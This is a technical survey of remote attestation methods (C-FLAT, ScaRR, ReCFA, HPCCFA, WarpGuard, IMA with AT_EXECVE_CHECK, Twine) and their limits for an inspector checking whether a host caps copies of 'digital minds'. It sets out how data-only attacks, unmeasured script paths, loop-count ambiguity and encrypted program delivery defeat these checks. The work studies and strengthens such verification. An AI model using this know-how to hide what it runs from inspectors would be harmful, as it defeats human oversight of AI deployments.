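- *Control-flow bending* works even with the strictest graph that an analysis of the code can produce. It exploits functions that can overwrite their own return addresses. Since a program may call such a function from many places, the graph allows it to return to any of them, and the attacker picks one. A shadow stack on the machine can stop this.
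- Attacks on the checks themselves have also succeeded. One exploited the moment between checking a destination and using it, another case of the TOCTOU gap. Another, CHOP, got round shadow stacks by misusing the way programs recover from errors.
- A plain programming mistake may send the program down the wrong branch with no attacker involved. Control-flow integrity doesn't treat this as a violation.

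In each of these cases, the inspector would receive the same hash as if nothing had happened. A scheme that reports only whether the local checks passed has the same weakness, because an attack that the checks miss does not appear in the report. A full log records the unusual path, and the inspector could re-examine an old log after someone discovers a new kind of attack.

Ammar and colleagues therefore reject the view that control-flow attestation merely moves these checks to another computer. Their argument is convincing about what the evidence contains, but less convincing about how verifiers currently use it. If the inspector's software only compares each jump with the graph, it will miss many of the same attacks as a check on the machine would. She can catch more of them if she also matches calls with returns and knows which actions somebody authorised. Even then, she would want the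 engine to block the bad jumps it can recognise. CFA+, a 2024 design, combines blocking with attestation, though Ammar and colleagues warn that the overhead of running both could discourage people from using them together.

### Attacks that change only data

A *data-only attack* alters a program's data without adding code or taking a branch the program doesn't contain. Some of these attacks still send the program down a path it shouldn't take in the circumstances. In the engine, an attacker might change the stored value that records whether the user is an administrator from no to yes. The engine then follows 1, 2, 4. Control-flow integrity and a verifier who checks only the graph both accept this path because it is legitimate.

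Other attacks don't change the path the program takes. Abera and colleagues give the example of a program that reads data from memory and sends it over a network. If an attacker replaces the stored address of the data with that of a secret key, the program sends out the key while following its usual path. C-FLAT can't detect this, and neither can *LO-FAT* (2017), which uses the same idea but detects branches in hardware.

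The table shows what each kind of attack on the engine would leave in a complete log of its branches.

| What the attacker changes | Effect on the engine | Trace in the log | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A return address | Jumps from an ordinary request to an administrator's command | A jump that isn't in the graph | The graph |
| The result of the administrator check | Obeys a command from an ordinary user | A legitimate path, wrong for this user | A record of who sent the message |
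| The number of times a loop should run | Repeats an action too often | An unusual count | The expected count |
| The stored number of the mind file to load | Loads a different mind | None | Evidence about the data |

A small mistake could produce the case in the last row. Suppose the engine stores ten settings one after another in memory, followed by the number of the mind file. If it doesn't check that a setting's number is between 1 and 10, a request to change setting 11 will change the mind file's number instead. The engine makes the same jumps as it would for setting 5.

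*Data-flow attestation* adds evidence about the values a program used. Recording every value would take too many resources, so *OAT* (2018) checks only variables that attackers are likely to target. These include variables that decide which branch the program takes, and others that affect the outcome but not the path, such as a stored command. The programmer has to mark variables of the second kind, although the tool finds related ones automatically. If the engine's developer forgot to mark the number of the mind file, an attack on it could go unnoticed.

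*DIALED* (2021), which builds on Tiny-CFA, records the program's inputs instead. It counts any value the program reads from outside its current stack as an input, including network messages and sensor readings, as *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) explains. The verifier already has the code and the log of branches, so with the inputs she can rerun the program on her own computer and follow each value as it changes. For the faulty engine, she would see the request for setting 11 arrive and the engine overwrite the number of the mind file with the new value.

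DIALED is designed for the smallest microcontrollers, which run short programs with few inputs. An engine's inputs would include the mind file and everything the mind saw or heard, so a full record would be enormous and would give the inspector a copy of somebody's private experience. She would also need enough computing power to run the mind again, and running it would create another copy of the mind.

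Even a perfect replay shows only whether the engine processed its inputs correctly. If the host sends a valid command to load an unlicensed mind file, the engine follows a legitimate path, no variable changes improperly, and the replay matches.

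## Does control-flow attestation work on servers, enclaves and GPUs?

Researchers designed most control-flow attestation schemes for microcontrollers, which usually run a single short program. An engine for digital minds would run on servers, where programs are larger and take far more branches each second. Assume that a server core executes 3 billion instructions a second, that one instruction in six is a branch, and that the log stores 8 bytes for each branch. Every second, the log then grows by

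3 billion ÷ 6 × 8 bytes = 4 billion bytes

or about 4 GB per core. A server with 64 busy cores would produce 256 GB a second. A 10-gigabit network connection carries at most 1.25 GB a second, so it couldn't keep up with even one core.

A conditional branch has only two possible destinations, both fixed by the program's code, so the log can record which one the program took with a single bit instead of a full address. LiteHAX, a microcontroller design, already does this, according to *Efficient Control Flow Attestation by Speculating on Control Flow Path Representations* (Tyler, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025). If every branch on the server were conditional, the log would shrink from 4 GB to 62.5 MB a second. The log still needs an address for returns and for calls through a pointer, because an attack could send them almost anywhere.

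### Compressing the log

Tyler and colleagues shorten the log further with RESPEC-CFA, a design for microcontrollers with TrustZone. A small program occupies a small part of memory, so the addresses in its log tend to start with the same digits. Some entries also occur much more often than others. The verifier analyzes earlier logs of the same program, and its next challenge to the device includes the number of leading digits to treat as shared and a table that gives the most common entries the shortest codes.

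In the paper's example, a branch leads to address 08246188. The device drops the first half, which matches the previous entry's, and uses the table to replace the remaining 6188 with a two-bit code. The verifier reverses both steps to recover the full log.

In tests on six programs, including a syringe pump and a GPS receiver, RESPEC-CFA reduced the log by 69% to 90%. Combining it with SpecCFA, an earlier method that replaces common sequences of branches with short symbols, raised the reduction to between 91.5% and 99.7%. At those rates, the 4 GB a second from a server core would become 12 to 340 MB a second. The log might shrink less on a server, because the tested programs repeat a few loops and RESPEC-CFA relies on code staying at fixed addresses. Compression also doesn't remove the work of recording each branch, which can slow a program more than storing or sending the log does.

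### Cutting the path into pieces

*ScaRR* (Toffalini, Losiouk and colleagues, 2018) describes a design for virtual machines in a cloud. Like C-FLAT, the design hashes the path, but it cuts the path at *checkpoints*. These include the start and end of each thread, each call to the operating system or a library, and each pass through a loop. The machine lists the calls, returns and branches between one checkpoint and the next, hashes the list, and reports the hash with the names of the checkpoints.

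A program with 20 two-way branches in a row has over a million paths. With a checkpoint after every five branches, each of the four pieces has only 32 paths, so the verifier needs 4 × 32 = 128 reference values. The verifier looks up each piece's hash in a database built from the program's source code, checks that each piece starts where the previous one ended, and uses a shadow stack to check returns.

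Toffalini and colleagues tested ScaRR on SPEC CPU 2017, a standard set of demanding programs. The attested machine produced between 250,000 and just over 400,000 hashes a second. The verifier checked about 2 million a second, so it could keep up with roughly five such machines. A million hashes took about 80 MB before compression and less than 4 MB after.

These speeds suggest that some programs slow down a lot. A core that takes 500 million branches a second could run at full speed only if each hash covered more than 1,000 branches. But ScaRR starts a new hash at every pass through a loop, and many loops contain only a few branches.

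### Leaving out the repetition

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *ReCFA*, do without both the source code and the database of paths. Their tool adds recording instructions to a finished program, and the machine then condenses the log in three stages:

1. It leaves out any direct call that is certain to follow the previous event. This removed about 40% of the places in the code where the tool would otherwise have recorded a direct call.
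2. It *folds* loops and recursive functions, so that each distinct path through a loop appears only once.
3. It compresses any sequences that still repeat.

The verifier reverses the compression and restores the missing calls, but doesn't unfold the loops. It checks call and jump destinations against a list of permitted ones, and checks returns with a shadow stack.

On programs from SPEC CPU 2006, an older version of the same test set, ReCFA removed 93.2% of the recorded events and increased running time by 42.3% on average. The results varied widely. A video encoder took 41 seconds instead of 28, and its 2 billion events fitted into 2.6 MB. A compiler, whose path depends heavily on the code it compiles, took up to 4.6 times as long, and ReCFA removed only about half of its events.

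Folding also removes information that the inspector may need. Suppose the engine's message queue contains three commands from administrators and seven ordinary requests. The folded log contains one copy of each path, and it would look the same if there were 300 commands from administrators. C-FLAT detected two of the three attacks on the syringe pump from the number of times a loop ran, and ReCFA would probably miss both. If the engine started copies of a mind in a loop, the inspector couldn't tell from a folded log whether it had started ten or thirty.

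### Numbering the paths

Yadav (2026) argues in *Whole-Program and Non-Bare-Metal Control-Flow Attestation* that earlier schemes generally recorded only parts of a program because recording all of it was too slow. C-FLAT, for instance, switches to the protected side of the processor at every branch it records. Blast, which Yadav and Ganapathy first published in 2023, keeps the log in the program's own memory instead. Extra instructions check that none of the program's writes overwrites the log.

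Blast also logs fewer entries by using Ball-Larus numbering, a method from software profiling that gives each loop-free path through a function its own number. In the four-block engine from the C-FLAT example, the branch to the administrator's block could add 0 to a counter and the branch to the ordinary block could add 1. Path 1, 2, 4 then has the number 0, and path 1, 3, 4 has the number 1. For a function with 20 two-way branches in a row, Blast can log one number instead of 20 branches, and the verifier can work out from that number which way each branch went.

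Blast increased running time by an average of 67% on a set of benchmark programs for embedded devices. Unlike C-FLAT's test, this one covered whole programs, but they were still much smaller than an AI engine.

ScaRR and ReCFA both rely on the operating system's kernel to protect the evidence. That is reasonable if the attacker is an outsider who has broken into one program, but the capped host controls the kernels on its own servers. Yadav finds earlier schemes insecure against a kernel-level attacker and proposes Sulfur, which runs the attested program on a specially built operating system that uses Arm processor features to restrict what even a kernel can do with the program's memory. This adds 1.94% to the overhead of attestation on ordinary Linux. A server with a different type of processor could instead run the program in a confidential virtual machine and include the kernel in the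 launch measurement, but the inspector would then have to trust that nobody takes over the kernel later.

### One enclave checks another

In *HPCCFA*, Pott, Wilke and colleagues (2026) add a second enclave on the same machine to check the first enclave's path through its code and detect attacks that launch measurement misses. They assume that the attacker wants to extract secret data, controls the host's operating system and can redirect the first enclave's execution, but can't break the enclave hardware.

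The evidence comes from *hardware performance counters*, registers that count events inside the processor. HPCCFA uses only the counts that are the same whenever the same instructions run, such as the number of instructions completed or branches executed. It leaves out counts that vary from run to run, such as the number of times the processor fails to find data in its fast memory.

The researchers built it on Keystone, an open-source system for enclaves on RISC-V processors. Keystone has a small trusted program, the *security monitor*, which controls every switch into and out of an enclave. A check works like this:

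1. The security monitor starts the counters and lets the first enclave run. The host can't access the memory that it shares with the enclave.
2. The enclave asks the host for a service, such as sending a message. The security monitor takes over, stops the counters, and saves their values along with the enclave's current position in its code.
3. The second enclave works out whether any path in the control-flow graph leads from the previous position to this one and produces those counts.
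4. If such a path exists, the security monitor unblocks the shared memory and the host can read the message. If not, the security monitor stops the first enclave and keeps the memory blocked.

An attacker may therefore control the first enclave for a while, but nothing that enclave writes to shared memory gets out until the check has passed. The enclave takes no part in recording its own path, so an attacker inside it can't falsify the counts. The attacker can't remove the second enclave either, because the first enclave's launch measurement covers the expected hash of its checker, and the first enclave can't run without that checker.

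This has the same drawback for the inspector as attesting control-flow integrity checks. She sees only a launch measurement showing that the check is in place, and has no log to re-examine if the check misses an attack.

### Why long sequences defeat the check

The counters give totals rather than a list of branches, so the second enclave has to check whether any legitimate path could have produced them. Suppose the enclave's code has a direct route from one exit to the next, with two loops along the way.

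| Part of the path | Instructions | Branches |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 50 | 5 |
| Each pass through loop A | 10 | 1 |
| Each pass through loop B | 7 | 2 |

If the program goes through loops A and B twice each, the counters read 50 + 20 + 14 = 84 instructions and 5 + 2 + 4 = 11 branches. If an attacker makes the program run extra code with 3 instructions and 1 branch, the totals become 87 and 12. No combination of whole passes through A and B gives both totals, so the check fails and the monitor stops the enclave.

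But if the code also contains a short loop C, with 3 instructions and 1 branch per pass, one pass through C would produce exactly the extra counts, and the attack would go undetected.

In general, the second enclave looks for whole numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, none of them negative, for which

m = p + x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + ... + xₙvₙ

where m is the set of measured counts, p is the set for the direct route, and each v is the set for one pass through a loop. The check accepts any number of passes, even through a loop that the source code always runs exactly 16 times. A long stretch of code contains more loops, and its larger totals leave room for more combinations. Eventually almost any measurement has an innocent explanation.

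Pott and colleagues tested this on a small RISC-V board with two programs, one that prints a greeting and one that creates a cryptographic key, signs a message and verifies the signature. They recorded a legitimate run of each, made small changes such as adding, removing or replacing a single block of code, and counted how many changes the check detected. On the greeting program, with the three counters the board can record at once, the check detected 92% to 98% of the changes to blocks.

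The cryptographic program was much harder. The table shows two averages for it. One counts every segment between exits equally, and the other gives more weight to segments with more instructions.

| Set-up | Detected, segments equal | Detected, weighted by length | Running time | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | – | – | 0.81 s | – |
| 3 counters, 30 segments | 74–75% | 0% | 1.88 s | 1 min 29 s |
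| 17 simulated counters, 30 segments | 89–91% | 0–13% | Not measured | 1 min 40 s |
| 17 simulated counters, 102,619 segments | About 100% | About 100% | 11.7 s | 23 min 13 s |

The two averages differ so much because the check works well on the program's many short segments but almost always fails on the few long ones, where the program does most of its computing. Extra counters helped little because most counted instructions the program hardly used.

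The check became reliable when Pott and colleagues added 49 more exits to the code, some of them inside loops, which split the run into 102,619 segments. The program then took 14.4 times as long as without checking. They think better engineering could halve the measurement overhead. Only 788 of the segments were distinct, so reusing earlier results would have cut the checking time from 23 minutes to just over one minute.

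Some of this hasn't been tested on a working system. The board can't record 17 counters at once, so the researchers calculated the values from the recorded run. The second enclave wrote the counts to a file for a separate Intel server to analyse, rather than checking them itself. The current version doesn't handle recursive functions. An attacker might also still leak information by affecting the processor's timing, which blocking the memory doesn't prevent.

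An AI engine would be a difficult case because it spends most of its time in loops that multiply large matrices. The researchers expect the method could move to Intel's TDX, and they found that counters on Intel processors give repeatable readings. However, only Intel can change the TDX module.

### Following work from the CPU to the GPU

A log of the CPU's branches leaves out most of what an AI engine does, because the CPU prepares the data and then launches programs on the GPU to do the heavy calculation. These programs are called kernels, but they are unrelated to an operating system's kernel. The firmware reports from NVIDIA's GPUs don't identify these programs either.

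GPU programs can also have exploitable bugs. Guo and colleagues showed that an overlong input can overwrite a return address on an NVIDIA GPU, much as it can on a CPU. Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *WarpGuard*, describe what they call the first control-flow attestation for both processors together. Most of the team works at NVIDIA. WarpGuard makes three kinds of record:

- On the CPU, it records each block of code that runs and the thread that ran it.
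- At each launch, it records a hash of the GPU program, the number and grouping of its threads, and the place in the CPU's code that launched it.
- On the GPU, it records each block of code that runs.

A GPU program may have thousands of threads, and a separate log for each would be enormous. But NVIDIA's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called *warps*, and the threads in a warp normally execute the same instruction at the same time. WarpGuard therefore makes one 16-byte record for each warp, so a program with 32,000 threads produces 1,000 records for each block. If the threads in a warp take different sides of a branch, the GPU runs one side after the other and WarpGuard records both.

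The verifier has a control-flow graph for the CPU program and one for each GPU program, plus a list of which GPU programs each part of the CPU's code may launch and with how many threads. The list matters because an attacker could replace one approved GPU program with another. In one example, an attacker replaces a robot's obstacle detector with a legitimate model meant for a different task, which reports "no obstacle" for most images. Both processors would still follow valid paths, so only the launch record would reveal the switch.

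| Attack | What would reveal it | State of the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Redirecting the CPU program | An illegal jump in the CPU's records | Collects these records but doesn't check them |
| Redirecting a GPU program | An illegal jump in the GPU's records | Detected Guo and colleagues' attack in a test |
| Altering a GPU program before launch | An unknown hash | Records the hash for a person to check |
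| Launching the wrong approved GPU program | A hash not permitted at that place | Records the launch for a person to check |
| Changing the number of threads | A launch setting not on the list | Records the setting for a person to check |

The design requires a cryptographic hash, but the prototype uses FNV-1a, a fast 64-bit hash that isn't meant to resist deliberate collisions. An attacker might therefore be able to alter a GPU program without changing its approved hash.

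### What GPU tracing costs

Lindenmeier and colleagues tested WarpGuard on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and similar devices. They ran SPECaccel 2023, a set of scientific programs meant for servers, and eight AI models for tasks such as recognising images. WarpGuard can record every block or, to save time, only the start of each function. The table shows how many times longer the work took with WarpGuard running.

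| Workload | Recording every block | Recording only functions on the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| SPECaccel programs | 2.4 to 128 times (average 39.3) | 1.2 to 113 times (average 26.7) |
| AI models | 15.5 to 120 times | 1.9 to 6.9 times |

The researchers call these overheads moderate, which is hard to accept for the slower cases. With every block recorded, the object detector YOLOv3-Tiny processed only 0.22 queries a second. An image-sharpening model produced 3.2 million records, or about 51 MB, for each GPU launch. The CPU couldn't forward or check records at that rate. Recording only functions is much faster, but it would miss an illegal jump within a function.

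Most of the delay came from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording instructions, not from WarpGuard's own code. Hardware could do some of this work. Many Intel and Arm processors can record branches, and the researchers cite overheads below 5% for attestation that uses this feature on CPUs. Toffalini and colleagues chose not to use Intel's version, partly because earlier projects had lost some of the records. Lindenmeier and colleagues know of no publicly available equivalent on NVIDIA's GPUs.

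WarpGuard's assumptions fit a robot better than a data centre run by a suspect. It trusts the operating system, the GPU drivers and the software that collects the records, and is designed for an outside attacker who sends harmful data to the robot's sensors. But the capped host could replace the driver and send the inspector fake records. A GPU program under attack may also be able to erase entries from its own trace before the CPU collects them. Sending the records more often shortens the time for this but doesn't prevent it.

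The design also leaves out GPU programs that AI software such as PyTorch compiles while it runs, because nobody can draw up their graphs in advance. It doesn't cover new code that an attacker writes into GPU memory or attacks that change only the GPU's data. The hash of a GPU program covers its instructions but not the weights it processes, so two models that use the same GPU programs could leave the same launch records.

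### Libraries, verifiers and products

Most server software depends on shared (or *dynamically linked*) libraries, and an AI engine may do nearly all its calculation in them. The schemes for servers give them little support. ScaRR cuts the path whenever the program calls a library, so its hashes don't cover what happens inside, and its threat model excludes code loaded at runtime. ReCFA doesn't record calls to library functions and assumes that an attacker can't load unexpected code. Yadav's thesis includes a test of Blast with a standard C library but describes the results as preliminary. WarpGuard can trace closed-source libraries on the CPU and GPU because it adds its recording instructions as the program runs, though this causes the slowdown already described.

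The verifier needs a control-flow graph of each library as well as of the program. If an engine uses five libraries and the inspector has approved four versions of each, the versions can be combined in 4⁵ = 1,024 ways. She could keep one graph for each of the 20 library versions, instead of one for each combination, and join the right ones for each server, using a load-time record such as IMA's log to see which versions the engine loaded. The joined graph would still have to show which library function each call may reach.

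These schemes also add little to the small body of work on verifying the evidence. ScaRR's verifier shows that simple checks can be fast, but it only compares hashes with a database and matches calls with returns. WarpGuard's prototype doesn't check the CPU's records and relies on a person to check the launch records. In HPCCFA's slowest test, verification took 23 minutes for less than 12 seconds of execution. None of these verifiers checks whether anyone had authorised a legitimate path.

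Toffalini and colleagues wrote several years ago that no reliable runtime attestation products were on the market. HPCCFA and WarpGuard, both from 2026, are still research prototypes, and neither paper names a commercial cloud or AI service that offers control-flow attestation.

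## What does a measurement of an interpreter say about the file it runs?

Launch digests, load-time logs and branch traces all provide evidence about the engine, but a cap on copies applies to minds. An engine is an *interpreter*, a program whose behaviour is set by another file that it reads as data, so the inspector could have perfect evidence about the engine's code and still not know which mind it is running.

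### One hash for every program

Let I be the interpreter, p the program file it reads, and x the input that arrives while it runs. Then

behaviour = I(p, x)

A measurement of the interpreter is hash(I), which does not depend on p or x. If the host replaces p with another file, the behaviour may change completely, but hash(I) stays the same.

Suppose an interpreter supports two instructions. D doubles the current number, and A adds the positive number written after it. The table shows what the interpreter does with three program files when the input is 5.

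| Program file | Output |
|---|---|
| A 1, D | 12 |
| A 9, D | 28 |
| D, A 1 | 11 |

The interpreter's hash is identical in all three cases. An inspector who has only the hash and the input can't tell what the output was, but she can rule out 3, because neither instruction makes a number smaller.

hash(I) supports a claim about behaviour only if the claim is true for every p and every x that the host could supply. For the toy interpreter, "the output is at least as large as the input" is such a claim. A general-purpose interpreter, such as Python's, can carry out any calculation that fits into the machine's memory and the time available, so very few interesting claims are true for every p and x. Those that are true are mostly about what the interpreter prevents. For example, if it has no code for opening a network connection, no program file can make it open one unless the file exploits a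 bug.

An engine for digital minds is probably less general than Python, so its hash might show that the machine isn't serving web pages. But the inspector wants to tell a licensed mind from an unlicensed one, and the hash can't show which is running because the same engine can run both.

She could also ask for hash(p). That may be enough for an ordinary script, but p can itself be an interpreter. The host might run a Python program that emulates another computer, and start an engine inside it. Both hashes would then match their reference values, even though the behaviour would depend on a file that counts as part of the input x. Whoever takes the measurement decides where the program ends and the input begins, and the host can try to put the important file in the unmeasured input.

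### Why it doesn't help to mark the file as data

The rule that a processor won't execute data keeps an attacker from adding machine code, but it doesn't necessarily keep out an unlicensed mind file.

The rule doesn't apply to p because it covers only memory from which the processor fetches instructions. While an interpreter runs p, the processor fetches instructions from the interpreter's pages, and the interpreter reads p as data, as it would a photograph. In the toy example, the processor never executes the letter D. The interpreter compares D with the instructions it supports, then executes its own code for doubling. A mind file would run equally well from non-executable memory.

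Similarly, a Linux administrator can mark a disk as "noexec", and the kernel then refuses to execute programs stored on it. Salaün (2024), a kernel developer, explains that this works for compiled programs but not for scripts in languages such as Python or Perl. The reason, according to the documentation for one of Linux's security modules, is that scripts are "merely text files that are read".

The rule can slow down interpreters that translate p into machine code, because the processor must be allowed to execute the result. In *WaTZ*, Ménétrey, Pasin and colleagues (2022) had to modify the protected kernel of an Arm device to permit this, and their translated programs ran 28 times faster on average than interpreted ones. A host without executable memory would lose that speed but could still run any program. It might lose nothing with a file of model weights, since the file contains numbers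 for the engine to multiply and no instructions to translate.

### Two ways to run the same script

Linux scripts show how this affects a load-time log. A script is a text file of commands for an interpreter such as sh, the standard command shell. There are two common ways to run one:

- With the command ./script.sh, the user asks the kernel to execute the script. The kernel finds the interpreter's name on the script's first line and starts it.
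- With the command sh script.sh, the user asks the kernel to execute sh, which then opens the script and reads it.

A script's commands have the same effect whether a user executes the script directly or passes it to the interpreter as an argument, but IMA, the part of Linux that hashes files before they run, can record the two cases differently. Under a rule that covers executed files, IMA logs both the script and the interpreter in the first case. In the second, it logs only the interpreter, because the kernel received no request to execute the script.

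Someone who controls the host could hide a script from the inspector by running it as `sh script` instead of executing it directly. An administrator could widen IMA's policy to hash every file a program opens, but the log would fill up with entries for ordinary data files and still wouldn't show which files an interpreter had run as programs.

### A flag that lets the interpreter ask

Linux 6.14 added a way to close this gap. *Merge tag 'AT_EXECVE_CHECK-v6.14-rc1'* (Torvalds, 2025) brought it into the kernel in January 2025, six years after Salaün posted a first version.

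Programs normally use a request called execveat to ask the kernel to execute a file. With the new flag, AT_EXECVE_CHECK, the kernel carries out its permission checks on the file and reports whether it would have allowed the execution, but doesn't execute anything. The checks include the file's permissions, the noexec setting of its disk, and the rules of any security modules. When someone types sh script.sh on a system that uses the flag, five things happen:

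1. The kernel starts sh, and IMA logs it.
2. The interpreter opens the script.
3. It sends the kernel the open file with the flag set.
4. IMA hashes the script and logs it, if the policy covers executed files.
5. The kernel replies, and the interpreter decides whether to run the script.

The kernel's documentation recommends sending the open file rather than its name. Otherwise, an attacker could put a different file under that name after the check but before the interpreter reads it, which is another case of the TOCTOU gap.

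Two companion settings specify how interpreters should use the answer. An administrator's software can switch them on for a group of processes and lock them so that those processes can't switch them off.

| Require scripts to pass the check | Refuse typed commands | What the interpreter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Run everything (the default) |
| On | Off | Refuse scripts that fail, but accept typed commands |
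| Off | On | Run any script file, but refuse typed commands |
| On | On | Refuse both |

According to the documentation, interpreters should make the check even when both settings are off, and ignore the result. This helps an inspector because IMA can then log the script even if a failed check wouldn't stop it from running.

Some code has no file for the kernel to check. A program can pass commands to an interpreter through a pipe, or a user can type them in the command that starts the interpreter. Salaün says that there is no reliable way to identify where such code came from, and that a secure system should forbid it. The second setting is meant to block this kind of code.

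Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE), another part of Linux, had the same gap. It blocks files that don't come from a source the administrator trusts, such as a disk image whose contents the kernel verifies. Huang (2025) explains that IPE could apply its rules to an interpreter but not to the scripts the interpreter ran. Huang's patches make IPE evaluate a script when an interpreter sends it with the flag. The kernel accepted the patches (Linux kernel, *Merge tag 'ipe-pr-20251202'*, 2025), and Wu (2025), who submitted them, lists them for version 6.19.

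### The interpreter has to choose to ask

None of this happens unless the interpreter sends the request. An interpreter written before the flag existed will read a script without making it, so IMA and IPE won't check the script. An interpreter that does send the request can still ignore the result. Zohar (2024), who wrote the patch that connects the flag to IMA, notes that the kernel leaves enforcement to the interpreter's discretion, unlike its other integrity checks. The kernel also stores the two settings but relies on the interpreter to apply them.

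The interpreters have to be adapted separately. An experimental version of Python used the flag by the end of 2024, but in August 2025 Salaün still described adapting interpreters as one of the next steps. CLIP OS, a security-focused version of Linux, used an earlier form of the idea for more than a decade with its own modified copies of Python, Perl and Java, so the approach can work where one organisation controls all the software.

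IMA logs the interpreter's own hash, so the inspector can check which build ran. She could read each interpreter's source code, approve only builds that always query the kernel about a script before running it, and treat a server as non-compliant if any other build appears in the log. The claim that a build always does this is about I and holds for every p, so hash(I) can support it. The log then supplies hash(p).

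Her list would have to be thorough, because nearly any program that reads a file and acts on its contents can serve as an interpreter, including spreadsheets and text editors with their own command languages. If she approved one that didn't have scripts measured before running them, the host could run unmeasured scripts through it.

The design also assumes a different opponent, since it lets an administrator control what untrusted users run. When asked about an attacker who copies a script into a temporary file in memory, Salaün answers that such an attacker is already running malicious code, so script control can no longer help. But the capped host is itself the administrator, and it installs the interpreters, chooses the settings and writes the IMA policy. The inspector would therefore want all three to be part of a measured system image that the host can't change without changing the launch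 digest.

An engine could use the flag for mind files too. The documentation says that interpreters should check every file containing what they treat as executable code, and a mind file arguably qualifies. IMA would then log a hash of the mind file, but it would make only one entry, however many copies the engine started from that file.

### Asking a trusted interpreter about its program

The interpreter, rather than the kernel, could describe p and its execution to the verifier, since it already reads p and controls each step of that execution. *Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) proposed this.

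Their main complaint about ordinary attestation was that a hash identifies a program without showing how it behaves. The list of acceptable hashes also grows quickly. If users can install any combination of 10 patches, one program has 2^10 = 1,024 legitimate versions, or more if installation order matters.

They suggested attesting a *trusted virtual machine* instead. In this context, a virtual machine is an interpreter for portable programs, such as the one for Java, and not an imitation of a whole computer. The verifier checks the virtual machine by its hash in the usual way. After that, she can ask it about whatever it runs. Haldar and colleagues give several kinds of answer it could provide:

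- facts about the program's structure, for example that it can reach the network only through a restricted set of functions;
- facts about its present state or its input;
- the result of any test that the verifier sends, within limits set by the machine's owner.

Portable programs suit this because they keep information that compiled programs lose, such as the type of each value. They also run entirely under the virtual machine's control, so it can monitor them.

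Haldar and colleagues built two examples on a modified Java virtual machine, one of which was a simplified file-sharing network. Computers in such networks usually accept each other's messages as true, and attackers had exploited this to flood a victim with traffic. In the example, the verifier sent a small monitoring program that examined each outgoing message. The monitor checked that any address announced was the sender's own and that the sender had any file it offered. Exchanging 5,000 messages took about 10 seconds with or without the monitor, because the network was far slower than the checks.

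The other example was based on a project that searches for very large prime numbers on volunteers' computers. The server sent each computer a set of tests, and the virtual machine returned the results. From these, the server could tell how fast the computer was and how accurately it handled decimals, and choose suitable work for it.

For the capped host, the engine would take the place of the virtual machine. The inspector would check the engine's hash, then query it for which mind files it had open or how many copies it was running. The results relate much more directly to the licence terms than a hash does. They are true only if the engine reports accurately regardless of which file it reads, so somebody has to check the engine's code for that. A mind file that exploited a bug in the engine could change the results.

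The 2004 prototype by Haldar and colleagues also lacked trusted hardware, so the operating system attested to the virtual machine, but nothing attested to the operating system. They found that few existing program analysis methods tested for properties a remote party would care about. Most had been designed to protect a computer from the programs it downloads.

### A WebAssembly runtime in an enclave

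Later systems supply the missing hardware but ask a simpler question. WebAssembly, or Wasm, is a portable program format designed for web browsers and now also used on servers. Ménétrey, Pasin and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Trusted Runtime for WebAssembly with Intel SGX*, describe Twine, which puts a Wasm runtime inside an SGX enclave. The runtime is I, and the Wasm program, called a module, is p. Attestation works as follows:

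1. The runtime loads the module into the enclave and hashes it.
2. The module asks for a quote, SGX's signed report. It can add data of its own, such as a public key.
3. The runtime hashes the module's hash together with the added data.
4. SGX signs a quote that contains both this result and MRENCLAVE, the measurement of the enclave at launch.

The value from step 3 has the form

H(H(p) || data)

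The verifier compares MRENCLAVE with the reference value for the approved runtime, then works out the value she expects for the approved module and compares it with the one the runtime reports. The second comparison fails if the host loads another module, and the first fails if the host alters the runtime to report a false hash.

WaTZ, by much of the same team, does something similar with TrustZone on small Arm devices. TrustZone has no built-in attestation, so WaTZ signs its evidence with a key derived from a secret in the hardware. WaTZ relies on secure boot to keep a modified runtime off the device, whereas Twine's quote includes a measurement of the runtime.

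Twine can also enforce limits on every module. The runtime might let modules open only one part of the file system, or contact only certain web addresses, and the quote can include a hash of these rules. A verifier who had never seen the module would still know that it couldn't send data anywhere else, provided the runtime has no exploitable bugs, as Ménétrey and colleagues assume.

The design has had some commercial use. Credora, which scores the credit of cryptocurrency borrowers, ran its calculations on Twine at 0.7 to 1.17 times the speed of its original software.

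If the Wasm module in Twine were an engine that runs minds, the quote would identify the runtime and the engine but not the mind file that the engine opened afterwards, so an inspector still wouldn't know which mind was running. Twine encrypts the files that modules save and detects tampering with them, but it can't detect whether the host has replaced a file with an older version. A Wasm module can't rewrite its own code, so a hash taken at loading still describes the code later. A hash of a mind that learns would go out of date, because learning would change the data that make the mind what it is.

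Many services deliberately leave the program out of the attestation, because the host can see what an enclave contains at launch and a customer may want to keep her code secret. *On (the Lack of) Code Confidentiality in Trusted Execution Environments* (Puddu, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual solution, in which the customer attests a public runtime, opens an encrypted connection to it, and sends her program through that connection.

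In this arrangement hash(I) is enough for the customer, because she supplied p herself and the runtime's code shows that it will run what she sent. The inspector learns nothing about p from hash(I). If the host is also the customer, it can attest an approved engine to the inspector and then send that engine any mind file through a connection the inspector can't read.

### What the branches reveal about an interpreted program

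A control-flow log records which code the interpreter ran after it read the file, so it contains some evidence about p. The toy interpreter has one block of code for doubling and another for adding. When it runs "D, A 1", it jumps to the doubling block and then to the adding block. When it runs "A 1, D", it jumps to them in the opposite order, so the two programs produce different logs even though the interpreter's hash is the same for both.

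Real interpreters work much the same way. The first version of Wasm has 172 instructions, and a typical interpreter looks up each one in a table and jumps to the code that handles it.

Attacks on secret programs show how closely an interpreter's execution path follows the program it runs. Puddu and colleagues studied how a host could identify a secret Wasm program inside an SGX enclave from side effects such as timing and memory use. From a single run, they identified more than 45% of the executed instructions with certainty. Interpreted programs leaked far more than programs compiled to machine code, which gave away very little, because the interpreter executes several machine instructions for each Wasm instruction, and together these form a recognisable pattern. Berthilsson and Gehrmann (2025), in *Lost in the Pages*, attacked the same interpreter on SEV-SNP and recovered more than 70%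 of the code on average.

These attackers had to guess the interpreter's path from outside. An accurate branch log would contain the jumps, so a verifier could probably recover the exact sequence of instructions. The leak may also let a host learn a good deal about an interpreted program that its owner wanted to keep secret.

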